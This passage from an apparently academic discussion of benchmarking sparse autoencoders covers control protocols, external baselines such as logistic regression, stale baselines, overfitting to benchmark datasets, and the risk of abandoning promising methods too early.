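The second step is especially useful because it stops a designer from running the controls only on metrics where they are likely to fail. The fourth step also fits the evidence, since a control can do well at probing and badly at editing.

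The protocol has a narrower purpose than a suite with external baselines. A new SAE could pass all four steps and still classify worse than logistic regression. Someone who claims only to have built a better classifier has to beat logistic regression but doesn't need a frozen control. The two kinds of test belong together in a suite because designers often make both claims.

A suite would need to change some details of the protocol. It should choose among the three controls to suit the metric, whereas the protocol treats them alike. It should also require several seeds and ask for an interval, because the protocol's phrase "where feasible" allows a designer to report one run.

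Another weakness is that the controls get the same settings as the new SAE, which may not suit them. The control that failed to train, a JumpReLU SAE on Llama-3-8B, had the starting directions that the protocol recommends for a frozen decoder. Beating it proves nothing, so a suite should require each control to reach a minimum level of reconstruction, or allow the control to be retuned, before counting a win over it.

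### Stale baselines, overfitting and early methods

Baselines go out of date. RMU is no longer the strongest unlearning method, and prompting no longer leads on AxBench. An old baseline undermines only an SAE's wins, because an SAE that loses to an older method would also lose to a better one on the same test. A suite can limit the problem by dating each baseline, accepting new ones from anybody, and storing every method's output for each test example. New methods could then be added without rerunning the SAEs. SAEBench already keeps a frozen version of its code that reproduces the published results, and a suite with baselines would need both a frozen version and a current one.

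Designers may also overfit to the suite. If many groups adjust their SAEs until the score on the same 113 datasets rises, some of the improvement will be specific to those datasets. This can happen with any public benchmark, but a marginal-gain score also tempts designers to train latents on the benchmark's own labels, which would effectively make those latents linear probes. Entrants should have to declare any such use of the labels. The suite could also hold back some tasks and replace them regularly. AxBench's method makes this affordable for steering, since it can generate data for any concept that someone can describe, at less than $0.00006 per example. If an SAE's lead over the baselines disappears on new concepts, the lead was probably due to overfitting.

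The most serious worry is that such a suite would lead researchers to abandon promising methods too early. Logistic regression has had decades of refinement, and equal tuning time does not make up for that. Kantamneni and colleagues describe their negative results as one data point, not a wholesale critique of SAEs. A suite should therefore publish the gaps between SAEs and baselines without setting a minimum score that a method must reach to count as worthwhile. A new design that halves absorption but still loses to a dense probe has made progress on a known fault, and the suite should show both results side by side.

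Comparisons with external baselines can also show where a new method could improve. On AxBench, ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on one of the four combinations of model and layer, and Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that steering with activations could still improve. SAE designers could use similar evidence, especially if the suite reports separate results for scarce labels and unfamiliar data, where a method that performs worse on average may still be the best choice.
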